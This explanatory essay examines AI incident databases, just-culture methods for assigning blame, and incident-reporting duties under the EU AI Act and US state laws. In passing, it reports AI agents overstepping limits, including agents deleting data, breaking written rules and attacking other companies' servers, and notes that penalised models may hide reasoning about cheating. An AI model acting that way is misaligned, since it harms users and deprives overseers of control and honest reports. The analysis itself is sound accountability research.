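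A count of reported incidents has further problems, however well people code the incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a count mixes at least three things: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use leads to harm. If reports of harmful agent actions double in a year while the use of agents grows fourfold, and reporting habits stay the same, then the harm per use has halved. The same doubling would be alarming if use had not grown, because the harm per use would also have doubled.

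One record can also represent one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two incidents for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the remaining three, which combined many cases. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company's decision to publish a figure can therefore affect the trend more than changes in chatbot behavior do.

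The Agent Incident Registry is a particularly clear example of how the mix of records in a database can distort comparisons between systems. Among its records of generative systems that acted, the share with real harm was 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. However, 76 of the 83 records on assistants are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed flaws, which almost never involve a victim, compared with only 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue for this difference, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. They do not treat the adjusted figures as estimates of risk either, because some of the groups contain only one or two records.

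Counts can still show that a kind of failure happens, which is often what a manager who doubts it needs to know. Mengesha and colleagues also use them as a lower bound on harm, but this works only for confirmed incidents, since the AIID accepts allegations.

Incident databases can also reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker's instruction triggers the problem in every one. Their registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A developer who relies on InjecAgent alone has therefore not tested for this kind of failure. This gap is clear even without knowing how common failures with or without an attacker are.

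The incident counts in these databases are almost no help in deciding who was at fault in a single case. If a perfect database showed that users had caused 70% of past incidents, that might justify interviewing the user early, but it would not be evidence about whether there was a warning in this case or whether the user read it.

### The missing fields

When Wang and colleagues coded their incidents, they found that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID recorded five facts about what happened between the agent and the people around it:

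- how autonomously the agent was running;
- the number of steps it took after a person's last input, up to the harm;
- whether it had to pause at any checkpoint;
- whether anyone could undo the outcome;
- who suffered the harm.

The incidents that CSET annotated have a code for autonomy, and entries in the AIID name the parties allegedly harmed. The OECD's form has fields for autonomy and affected stakeholders, but none for checkpoints or reversibility. None of them records the number of actions since the last human input, which may be the most useful of these five details. If an agent took 200 steps after the user's last instruction, the user had little part in the final step, however the incident is labelled.

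Adding the fields will not be enough, because public sources rarely contain the information needed to fill them. Journalists report a deletion and the apology that followed, but seldom whether an approval step existed. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for the outcome of safeguards, but the sources don't give this information for 390 of the 487 records. The agent's level of access to tools is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues also could not analyse reversibility, because it had too little coverage.

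Only some of the five questions have public answers for the Deloitte report. Wang and colleagues coded autonomy as low and the failure mode as "failure goes undetected". The department that commissioned the report bore at least part of the harm, since it had paid for research it could not trust. The published facts do not establish how many steps the tool chain took without a person, or whether the firm's review included the references.

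A field that links repeated failures at the same organisation would also help. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described fake studies, attributed to real researchers, in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that Western Australia wanted its money back for a universities report that contained fake references and wrong sums. Coded separately, these are cases of overreliance, but linking them would let investigators ask what Deloitte changed after the first failure. To answer that, a database would have to record both when Deloitte wrote each report and when the errors came to light, because an earlier failure counts against the firm only if the firm knew about it before it did the later work.

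An investigator with access to the logs can supply most of this without waiting for new forms. All the databases accept some free text, and one sentence can state the facts that a later coder would otherwise have to guess: "The agent took 14 actions after the user's last message, no approval step covered the deletion, and the customer restored the data from a backup the next day."

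## Deciding who should answer for it

A log may show that an agent took 14 actions after the user's last message, but her employer still has to decide whether to discipline her. Industries that depend on staff admitting mistakes make that decision through a practice called just culture, in which the organisation protects people who honestly report errors and punishes only reckless or malicious conduct.

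The protection helps investigators learn what happened, because people who expect punishment for talking will tell them little. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, cites testimony to the US Congress that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors, and that staff often reported only what they could not conceal. A complete amnesty would not work either. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argues that staff would not find one credible, because they usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are.

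### Reason's culpability tree

Reason set out the procedure as a decision tree. Most accidents involve several unsafe acts by different people, and the investigator takes each act through the tree separately.

1. **Did the person intend the act, and did they intend the harm?** If they intended both, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts. Someone who slipped, or who meant the act but not its result, goes on to the next question.
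2. **Had they taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs?** This usually makes them highly culpable, but less so if they took the drug for an illness. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. He had been treating himself for a tapeworm with drugs that caused drowsiness.
3. **Did they knowingly break a safe operating procedure?** If so, the investigator checks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure is a "possible reckless violation". Breaking a bad one to get the job done is a "system-induced violation", and the problem lies more with the system.
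4. **Would a comparable person probably have done the same?** This is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. If the answer is no, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. A technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would fail the test, but he had largely taught himself, without adequate training or supervision. Reason treats this as a mostly blameless "system-induced error". Without such gaps, it would be a "possible negligent error".
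5. **Do they have a history of unsafe acts?** Anyone who gets this far has made a blameless error. A history suggests that they need training or would be safer in a different job.

James Reason suggests applying the substitution test by asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar mistake. He estimates that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but he bases this on experience and gives no data.

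Two of the most serious categories begin with the word "possible", so an employer should not treat them as verdicts. They identify the few people whose conduct needs a closer look, and Reason says the area around these categories requires careful judgement.

### Marx's three behaviours

Marx's 2001 primer used four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. He later reduced them to three. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* gives a response to each:

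| Behaviour | What the person was thinking | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | They did not choose to do it | A nurse transposes two digits in a dose | Console them and redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | They chose to do it, but did not see the risk or believed it was justified | A pharmacist rushes past warnings about drug interactions | Coach them, and remove whatever rewards the shortcut or makes the safe choice hard |
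| Reckless behaviour | They knew that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | A surgeon operates while drunk | Discipline them |

The line between at-risk and reckless behaviour depends on whether the person knowingly disregarded a serious risk, which is different from knowingly disregarding a rule. In one of Marx's examples, a new employee draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. To let the patient rest, she turns off the lights and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the rule is to label them at the bedside. She picks up another patient's tube by mistake, and her patient has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood.

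Reason's tree leads to "possible reckless violation", assuming the labelling rule was workable. Marx concludes that she was not reckless, because she saw no significant risk in walking to the nurses' station. He also asks whether she would have told the truth if she had known breaking the rule could lead to discipline. She might have said she followed the procedure, and the hospital would then not have known how the mix-up happened.

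Marx ignores the outcome when he judges conduct. In another of his examples, a technologist forges a colleague's initials rather than ask a supervisor she dislikes to check a unit of blood. The blood is the right type and nobody is harmed, yet he considers this the most culpable of his cases. Ignoring the outcome protects against the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured, and the rule applies equally to a user who carelessly approves an agent's command that happens to do no damage.

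### Dekker's restorative questions

Reason and Marx both start with the person who acted, whereas Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture Checklist*, starts with the harm. He asks who is hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need. He contrasts these questions with those of a "retributive" just culture: which rule someone broke, how bad the breach was, and what the consequences should be.

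A failure can hurt patients or customers, the practitioner involved (whom Dekker calls the "second victim"), the organisation and the surrounding community. A patient may need information and compensation, while a nurse may need psychological support and help returning to work. The practitioner also has obligations, such as telling the truth about her part and expressing remorse. Dekker accepts that some victims will be unwilling or unable to forgive.

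Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, describe a case from a Dutch hospital in which an infant with several congenital conditions died soon after an operation. The parents found the hospital's explanation unsatisfactory and threatened to sue. The hospital offered them a conversation with a retired surgeon unconnected to the hospital. After he answered their questions, they could accept the death as a plausible outcome of the care. The parents wanted an explanation from someone they could believe, and an investigation limited to the surgeons' culpability might not have given them one.

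### How schemes protect people who report

The best-known protected scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, first tried to collect reports itself, with little success. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

NASA's staff confirm receipt with the reporter, remove identifying details, and destroy the original once the information is in the database. Reports aren't anonymous from the start because staff may need to ask the reporter questions. The FAA's circular *AC 00-46E*, since replaced by a newer version, says that the FAA will not seek the reports and that NASA had kept them confidential for more than 34 years.

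The immunity is narrow. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if she meets certain conditions. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have revealed a lack of qualification or competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. She must also file a report within ten days of the violation. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports*, the ten days can instead start when she became aware of the violation or should have. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name.

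The European Union put similar protections into law with Regulation 376/2014 on civil aviation. It requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain events within 72 hours, and prevents employers from penalising them because of those reports. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. Employers must consult staff representatives and adopt written rules on just culture, and staff can complain to a national body if an employer breaks them. The regulation does not override national criminal law.

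English hospitals use a procedure closer to Reason's tree. NHS England's *A just culture guide*, published in 2018, kept decisions about blame out of safety investigations and was only for cases where managers already had concerns about an individual. Its first question was whether that person had intended harm. In 2025 NHS England's *Being fair tool* replaced it and changed the order. Managers now consider Dekker's three questions before they begin, and must already have started investigating the wider system. They then apply the substitution test. If comparable staff would have acted the same way, managers normally stop and return to investigating the system. They ask about workable protocols, deliberate harm, health and mitigating circumstances only if the case goes further.

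The new order is an improvement because a manager who begins by asking about malice already has a suspect in mind. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013) uses the older order, but it usefully recommends actions for both the employee and their manager, whatever the result.

### Evidence that the schemes work

Reporting has risen under schemes that protect people who report. According to Reason, the ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in all of 1995. British Airways promised not to discipline staff who reported incidents unless they had taken risks that no reasonably prudent employee would take. Reports at the airline more than tripled between 1990 and 1995.

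It is harder to show that safety improved. The number of British Airways reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, while staff filed more reports overall. The drop is encouraging, but the airline assigned the risk categories itself, and Reason gives no comparison with other airlines. He also describes a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in the accident rate. After a follow-up in which staff learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries were 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

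The most widely cited evidence for the restorative approach comes from Mersey Care, an NHS trust that adopted it in 2016. Northumbria University's *Restorative Just Culture CPD course launch* reports that disciplinary investigations fell by 85% and suspensions by 95%, even though the workforce more than doubled. Kaur, De Boer and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Restorative Just Culture* that the economic benefit was about £2.5 million, or 1% of the trust's costs.

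These results have several weaknesses. The university and the trust jointly sell a course on the approach, and two of the five people who wrote the study by Kaur and colleagues worked at the trust. They assumed, without measuring it, that half of the savings came from the new approach. Above all, suspensions measure what managers do to staff, and a trust could reduce them to zero by ignoring misconduct. *The last resort* says that reports of adverse events rose at Mersey Care, which is more relevant. Dismissals at a second trust, in Cornwall, fell from 21 in 2018 to none in 2020, according to RCN's *Breaking the mould restorative culture*, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, when hospitals had other reasons to keep their staff.

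Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite two reviews of research on just culture, one that found little empirical evidence in healthcare and another that found mostly theory. Their own study covers seven cases in which they had been observers or facilitators. *Effects of Just Culture and Empowerment on Patient Safety Activities* links just culture to safer practice among hospital nurses, but a survey of this kind cannot show which came first. Guides and charters do not remove fear by themselves. *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* cites an NHS staff survey in which 25.1% of respondents felt insecure about raising a concern, after two decades of attempts to end the blame culture.

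Protection probably increases reporting, at least where an independent body receives the reports. Whether it also reduces harm is much less certain and depends on what the organisation does with what it learns.

### Who draws the line

Marx acknowledges that what counts as reckless is partly a local decision. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he says that everyone would consider a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, while doctors on their rounds skip hand-washing about half the time and nobody disciplines them. A hospital can declare a practice reckless, but staff will stop believing that it is if managers tolerate it.

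This gives a lot of power to whoever applies the label. Marx reports that hospital staff gave "radically different" answers about accountability for the same hygiene lapse, depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had committed it. According to Dekker's checklist, the more powerful people are in an organisation, the fairer they find its retributive just culture.

Dekker proposes making the process explicit. As Dobbe summarises it, an organisation should separate decisions about who answers for a failure from performance reviews, allow appeals, include people who know the work, and settle in advance who chooses those people. The last step is easy to forget, but if the executive who bought an AI tool also appoints the panel that reviews its first serious failure, the panel is less likely to blame the purchase.

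An employer's internal process does not bind a prosecutor. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had given a patient the wrong drug, of criminally negligent homicide. She had used an override to take the drug from a dispensing cabinet. ECRI lists using overrides outside emergencies among common at-risk behaviours, for which it recommends coaching. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that hospital leaders now had to restore nurses' faith in just culture. An employer should therefore promise staff only what it controls, and tell them that a court may still see their statements.

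### Whether "at-risk behaviour" brings blame back

Critics argue that sorting conduct into the three behaviours is a milder way of blaming individuals. Dekker's *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* describes the popular version of just culture as based on "shades of retribution". Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues write that managers typically use culpability algorithms to issue warnings and suspensions. They also cite research linking retributive responses to poorer mental health, silence among staff and weaker learning.

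ECRI replies that coaching is not a mild form of discipline. A coach explains a risk the person had not seen, finds out why the shortcut was attractive, and changes the conditions that encouraged it. Formal counselling, however, is often the first step in a disciplinary process. ECRI concedes that many organisations wrongly treat every knowing breach of a rule as reckless, even when the breach is widespread.

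The category is useful only if managers change the conditions. If they coach one engineer for turning off approval prompts when the whole team does it, they have singled her out because her agent happened to delete something. The response also depends on whether she saw the risk at the time, and hindsight bias makes that hard to judge.

### Whether protecting staff fails the people harmed

Bereaved relatives may see a blameless review as professionals protecting one another. AvMA, a British charity for patients harmed by medical care, supports just culture but wants a national definition that gives fairness to patients and families the same weight as fairness to staff. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* describes how investigations can add to the original harm. It cites three needs that a restorative response should meet: a remedy for the harm itself, a fair process, and respectful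 treatment throughout.

Defenders reply that an employer can still compensate the victim when the employee is shielded from punishment. Marx holds the surgeon accountable for her choices and the hospital for the harm. He points to New Zealand, where injured patients claim from a public compensation scheme instead of suing the doctor, and can separately report recklessness to the regulator.

This reply works only if the other route exists. If a company promises its engineers immunity, refuses refunds and keeps the investigation secret, the people it harmed get nothing from the arrangement. Just culture protects individuals who come forward, and it gives a company no reason to expect the same leniency.

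### Employees who work with AI

An engineer who delegates a task to an AI agent is an employee, so these procedures apply to her with little change. NHS Digital's *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security* already extends them to data and security incidents. An employer can use Reason's tree to assess her approval of a command, then the actions of the colleague who granted the permissions and the manager who set the deadline.

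The substitution test is harder to apply when few people have experience with the tool. If only four people in a company have used an agent for more than a week, there may be no real peer group. The vendor's engineers are the wrong comparison because they know about weaknesses that a customer would not.

It is fairer to compare the person with others who do the same job, have used the tool for about as long, and have not heard what happened. The comparison should also take the product into account. NMC's *Promote a culture of openness and learning*, from the British nursing regulator, lists device and product design among the circumstances to consider. If no suitable peers exist, the answer should be "unsure". Managers using the NHS tool then ask about training, background and supervision. If an answer is unknown, they return to examining the system, unless they still suspect recklessness,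 wilful neglect or malice. This is a sensible default for new AI tools, which employers often introduce faster than they can train anyone.

Passing the substitution test clears the individual but not the practice, and the employer still has to answer for a safeguard that nobody uses.

Staff who were told to adopt a tool have a stronger defence than those who chose it. The employer decided to expose them to the risk, so it owes them training, time to check the output and a way to object. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a worker whose supervisor ordered him to ship badly packed, unlabelled dangerous goods. He objected six times. When inspectors found the load, he received fifteen fines of up to €1,500 each, which the authorities later withdrew. An employer that requires staff to use an agent should record their objections, so that the person who raised them is not blamed.

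An employer's instruction to use AI does not excuse everything an employee does with it. An engineer told to use an agent for testing has no authority to also give it the passwords to the live system. If she knew what the agent could do with them and had no need to share them, her employer's enthusiasm for AI does little to excuse her.

Some employees use AI tools their employer has not approved. Mui and colleagues recommend that hospitals review such use as a problem of governance and workflow, because nobody has validated the tool, logged its use or checked its privacy protections. The review should still establish whether the clinician understood the risk. Many people use an unapproved tool because the approved one is slow or there isn't one, and punishing the first to admit it would lead others to hide their use.

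### Consumers

No employer's promise covers a consumer. She can lose money, a refund or her account, and in some cases face a lawsuit. If she reports that an agent made a purchase she did not want, she may have to admit that she ignored a warning or broke the terms of use. The company that receives her report can use that admission against her.

The clinical review that Mui and colleagues propose does not cover patients who use consumer AI tools on their own. This is reasonable for a hospital, which has no access to the logs and no authority over the product, but it means the people with the least training also get the least formal review.

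Aviation's experience suggests that consumers should have their own reporting channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people will not report candidly to a body that may penalise them. It also counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation employees. A similar scheme for consumers would need an independent body to receive reports, and companies would have to promise not to use those reports to refuse refunds or close accounts, except in cases of fraud or deliberate abuse.

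Dekker's questions suit consumers better than Reason's tree because they begin with the loss and do not require an employer. They are hard to apply when the developer is a distant company with millions of users and responds only with an automated message, so no conversation takes place.

### Why a model needs correction, not discipline

Marx defines disciplinary action as harm that an authority imposes to deter future misconduct. Deterrence works on someone who remembers the threat and wants to avoid it. A user who scolds an AI agent only adds text to a conversation, and the next session usually begins without that text. Reprimanding the agent also doesn't give the people who were harmed the satisfaction that a colleague's remorse might, because the agent's apology is only more output.

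Correction does have a clear meaning. The developer can retrain the model, the deployer can change its instructions or remove a permission, and either can withdraw it. A penalty during training works by changing the model, so it is a correction too, though it may look like punishment. But penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that reasoning. Someone therefore has to check the correction by replaying the original situation rather than asking the model whether it has improved.

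Mui and colleagues want reviews of clinical AI to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", which fits this case well. A named person must be responsible for correcting the model by a set date, but nobody needs to condemn it. The formula is less complete for people, because a hospital still needs a way to deal with the rare clinician who knowingly endangers a patient. A hospital's review panel also cannot order an outside developer to retrain a model, so the accountable person at the hospital has to restrict or stop using the tool until the developer acts.

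### An invented case

A housing association tells all its rent officers to use an AI agent that reads tenants' accounts and drafts arrears notices. A written rule requires officers to open each account before they approve a notice, which takes about three minutes. The daily target is 200 notices.

One morning Dayo Bello approves 180 notices without opening the accounts. The agent had read the accounts before the overnight payments arrived, so 14 tenants who have paid their rent receive eviction threats. One of them, Piotr Lis, borrows £900 from an expensive lender and pays his rent again.

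The association first takes Bello's approval through Reason's tree:

- **Intention.** She meant to approve the notices but did not mean to send false ones.
- **Impairment.** There is no sign of any.
- **Knowing breach.** She knew the rule and broke it. Checking 200 accounts at three minutes each takes ten hours, and her working day is seven and a half. The rule was unworkable, so this is a system-induced violation.
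- **Substitution.** The tree has already produced a category, but Reason allows the test to inform a judgement like this one. The association shows the same screen and workload to six officers who have used the agent for about as long and have not heard about the incident. Five approve the batch unopened.

Marx would probably call this at-risk behaviour. Coaching Bello about late payments may help, but she will face the same choice tomorrow unless someone lowers the target.

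The operations director set that target, and her decision goes through the tree separately. She intended no harm and broke no written procedure, but she had read a report on the agent's trial that gave the three-minute figure. If comparable directors would have noticed the conflict, and she had the training and experience to notice it, the result is a possible negligent error. If nobody had timed the check, the association would have to ask whether a comparable director would have had someone time it.

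The result for Bello could change if she had learned on Monday that an earlier batch contained false notices, and had still approved Tuesday's batch in the same way. She would then have known about the risk, and recklessness would be a real possibility. But if she had warned her manager and he had told her to carry on, most of the responsibility would move to him.

Dekker's questions produce a different list:

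| Who is hurt | What they need | Whose obligation it is |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 tenants | A written withdrawal of the notice, an apology and an explanation | The association, that day |
| Piotr Lis | The second rent payment back, and the cost of the loan | The association, which can later seek a share from the agent's supplier |
| Dayo Bello | Support, a fair hearing and a return to normal work | Her manager |
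| The other officers | Enough time to check the accounts | The operations director |
| Other tenants | Confidence that future notices will be correct | The head of IT, by making the agent wait for overnight payments |

Bello, too, has an obligation to explain truthfully what she did and to speak to Lis if he wants to hear from her.

If the association used only the tree, it would probably clear Bello and leave Lis with his loan. The restorative questions would lead it to repay Lis, but on their own they might not reveal whether an officer had sent the notices out of spite. The association can use both at once. The tenants need their notices withdrawn whoever was at fault, so it can withdraw them on the first day, while it is still collecting evidence to judge Bello and the director.

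## When the reporting party has a stake in the answer

The housing association was judging its own failure, and blaming Dayo Bello would have been cheaper than lowering the daily target. Real companies are often in the same position. The company that built or runs an AI system usually holds the records, writes the first account, and may lose customers or a lawsuit over what it admits. Under some laws, its view of the cause also determines whether it must report to a regulator.

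### How blaming the user can cancel a report

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, its developer) must report any serious incident to national authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and handling emergency calls. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how the European Commission proposes to interpret this duty.

Paragraph 13 of the draft applies a but-for test to the incident or malfunction, which can be met even when a person makes the final decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a credit score wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable.

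Paragraph 14 limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It also excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users".

The two paragraphs are hard to reconcile when a person and a system both fail. The physician who accepted the wrong analysis also made an error. If the provider expected physicians to check every image, it can call her failure to check unexpected and conclude that it has nothing to report. An authority might well disagree, since research on automation shows that overreliance is predictable. But the provider decides first whether to report, so the authority may never hear of the case.

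The Commission also does not specify whose expectations count. If the provider's own expectations count, a company that never tested its screen on tired users has an advantage over one that did, because it can truthfully say it did not expect their mistakes. A better standard would be what a competent provider would have expected after reasonable testing.

By contrast, the EU Medical Device Regulation's definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and any inadequacy in the information the manufacturer supplied. The manufacturer therefore has to examine its own design before it can rule out an incident.

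Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls for a fire service. A rank of 1 means most urgent on one panel and least urgent on another. A dispatcher confuses the two, sends the only available engine to the wrong address, and someone dies. Under wording like the medical-device definition, this would be an incident even though the system ranked the calls correctly. Under the draft guidance, the provider could argue that the dispatcher made an unexpected error. It could also argue that nothing went wrong with the system, because the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance.

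The draft's narrower wording matters less for medical AI than the Commission's examples suggest. When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under the device rules. The narrower wording would matter more for systems not covered by a comparable sector law.

The authorities can also learn of a failure from the deployer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider, within 24 hours on the Commission's reading, and then the market authorities. This helps when the deployer wants to show that the product failed, but less when its own staff relied on the system too much, because the provider and deployer may then both prefer to call the event a mistake by one employee.

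### Investigating one's own system

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include updating the software of the components involved, changing configurations, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring and modifying logs.

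The rule protects evidence, but it only requires the provider to notify the authority, not to get its permission. A provider could notify the authority in the morning and install a patch that afternoon, even though the authority has seven days after receiving the notice to take measures. A careful provider would first save a working copy of the old version so that others could still replay the failure.

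These duties apply only to serious incidents. If the provider decides on the first day that a user's unexpected error caused the harm, it can conclude that Article 73 requires no investigation, although one might have shown that the screen misled the user.

The draft partly guards against this. A probable causal link is enough to require a report, and a provider can file an incomplete initial report to meet its deadline. The deadline is 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider should therefore report before the cause is settled, and say later if the evidence points to the user.

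### Whether the duty applies yet

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the exclusion for user errors is still a proposal.

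The start date of the reporting duty is less clear than most summaries suggest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the change as a delay of the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. However, the amended *Article 113* postpones only particular sections of Chapter III and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* accordingly lists the duty as applicable from August 2026.

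The postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that until those rules apply, no system legally belongs to the group whose incidents it must report. The duty is probably already in force, but authorities will likely struggle to enforce it before December 2027. For machinery, however, the Commission must write the reporting requirements into the machinery rules, with effect by August 2028, according to a commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

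Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55, which the draft guidance does not cover. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

### What California and New York ask about cause

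California's SB 53 requires a developer of frontier models to report only an incident's date, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not separately require the developer to state the cause.

Under the law's definitions, whether an event must be reported can depend on what caused the harm, and the developer is the first to judge this. One reportable event is harm from a "catastrophic risk", and the law's list of such risks includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or intervention. A developer that concludes a user directed the attack throughout can also conclude that this part of the definition does not apply. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

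New York's RAISE Act originally addressed cause in more detail than California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. It also held developers responsible for harm inflicted by another person only under certain conditions, including that the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill brought its definitions close to California's, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of California's usual 15 days.

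Under all these rules, whether an event must be reported depends on its cause, which is meant to keep trivial or unrelated events away from regulators. That is reasonable in principle, but the company with the most to lose is the first to judge the cause, often before it has finished reviewing the logs.

### "The user did it" and "the agent went rogue"

Companies can deflect blame onto the user or onto the AI system. They can say that the system worked and a person misused or misconfigured it, as Amazon said of the Kiro outage, or they can say that the agent "went rogue", which implies that the people acted properly and the system exceeded its instructions.

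A developer whose own agents cause harm during a test has no customer to blame, unlike a company that sells a tool, so it is more likely to emphasise the agents' unexpected behaviour. That explanation can also make the product look good, since an agent that escapes a test environment sounds highly capable.

The word "rogue" is often too broad to explain anything. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) applies it to an agent that exceeds its authority, misinterprets its instructions, exploits unintended capabilities or ignores guardrails while pursuing a legitimate objective. That definition covers both Operator buying eggs for the journalist and an agent breaking into another company's servers.

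*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) distinguishes instructions from access. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Brinsa also imagines a user who asks an agent to resolve a complaint and expects a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has let it send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends private information to a stranger, "user error" and "rogue agent" would each leave out at least two of the decisions that made this possible.

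The labels can also have legal value. At a Senate hearing in autumn 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the main federal statute applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. A company that can show nobody intended the intrusion may therefore have a defence to a hacking charge.

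The same account can also hurt the company, because an agent that nobody controlled is evidence of poor oversight. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and accused the company of lacking proper oversight. He used the phrase "rogue AI" in the accusation.

### The FTC chairman's answer

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a question at a Reuters event in Austin about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Bolt (2026) transcribes his reply in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Ferguson said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that in many cases companies had announced that agents broke loose, and audit trails later showed that "they were instructed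 to go do things and they did it". He compared the agent to a hammer and said that a hammer's user should suffer the consequences of what he does with it.

Ferguson is right that we should start with the instructions. A company that says its agent disobeyed should be able to produce the order it gave. But in the passage Bolt transcribes, Ferguson cites no case in which an audit trail contradicted a company. His only illustration is a joke about a man who tells a computer to hack a website and is shocked when it does.

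The comparison with a hammer also fits badly when an agent is given a lawful goal and chooses an unlawful way to reach it. "It was told to do it" is then true only of the goal. Whoever attributes fault should quote the instruction, name the first step that went beyond it, and identify who made that step possible.

Ferguson's earlier record shows the limits of his position. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, its provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer intends an unlawful one. On the day of his dissent, he also supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025.

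His view therefore makes it harder for a company to blame an agent it ran itself, but the maker of a tool can still blame the customer who used it. The view helps with Brinsa's private email only if someone also asks who left out the confirmation step.

None of this is a rule, and no court has adopted it, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a federal standard in practice. Under that standard, companies will need permanent records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and which limits applied. Investigators need the same records, though they cannot determine from a log alone whether someone should have granted the permission.

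### How OpenAI described its own incidents

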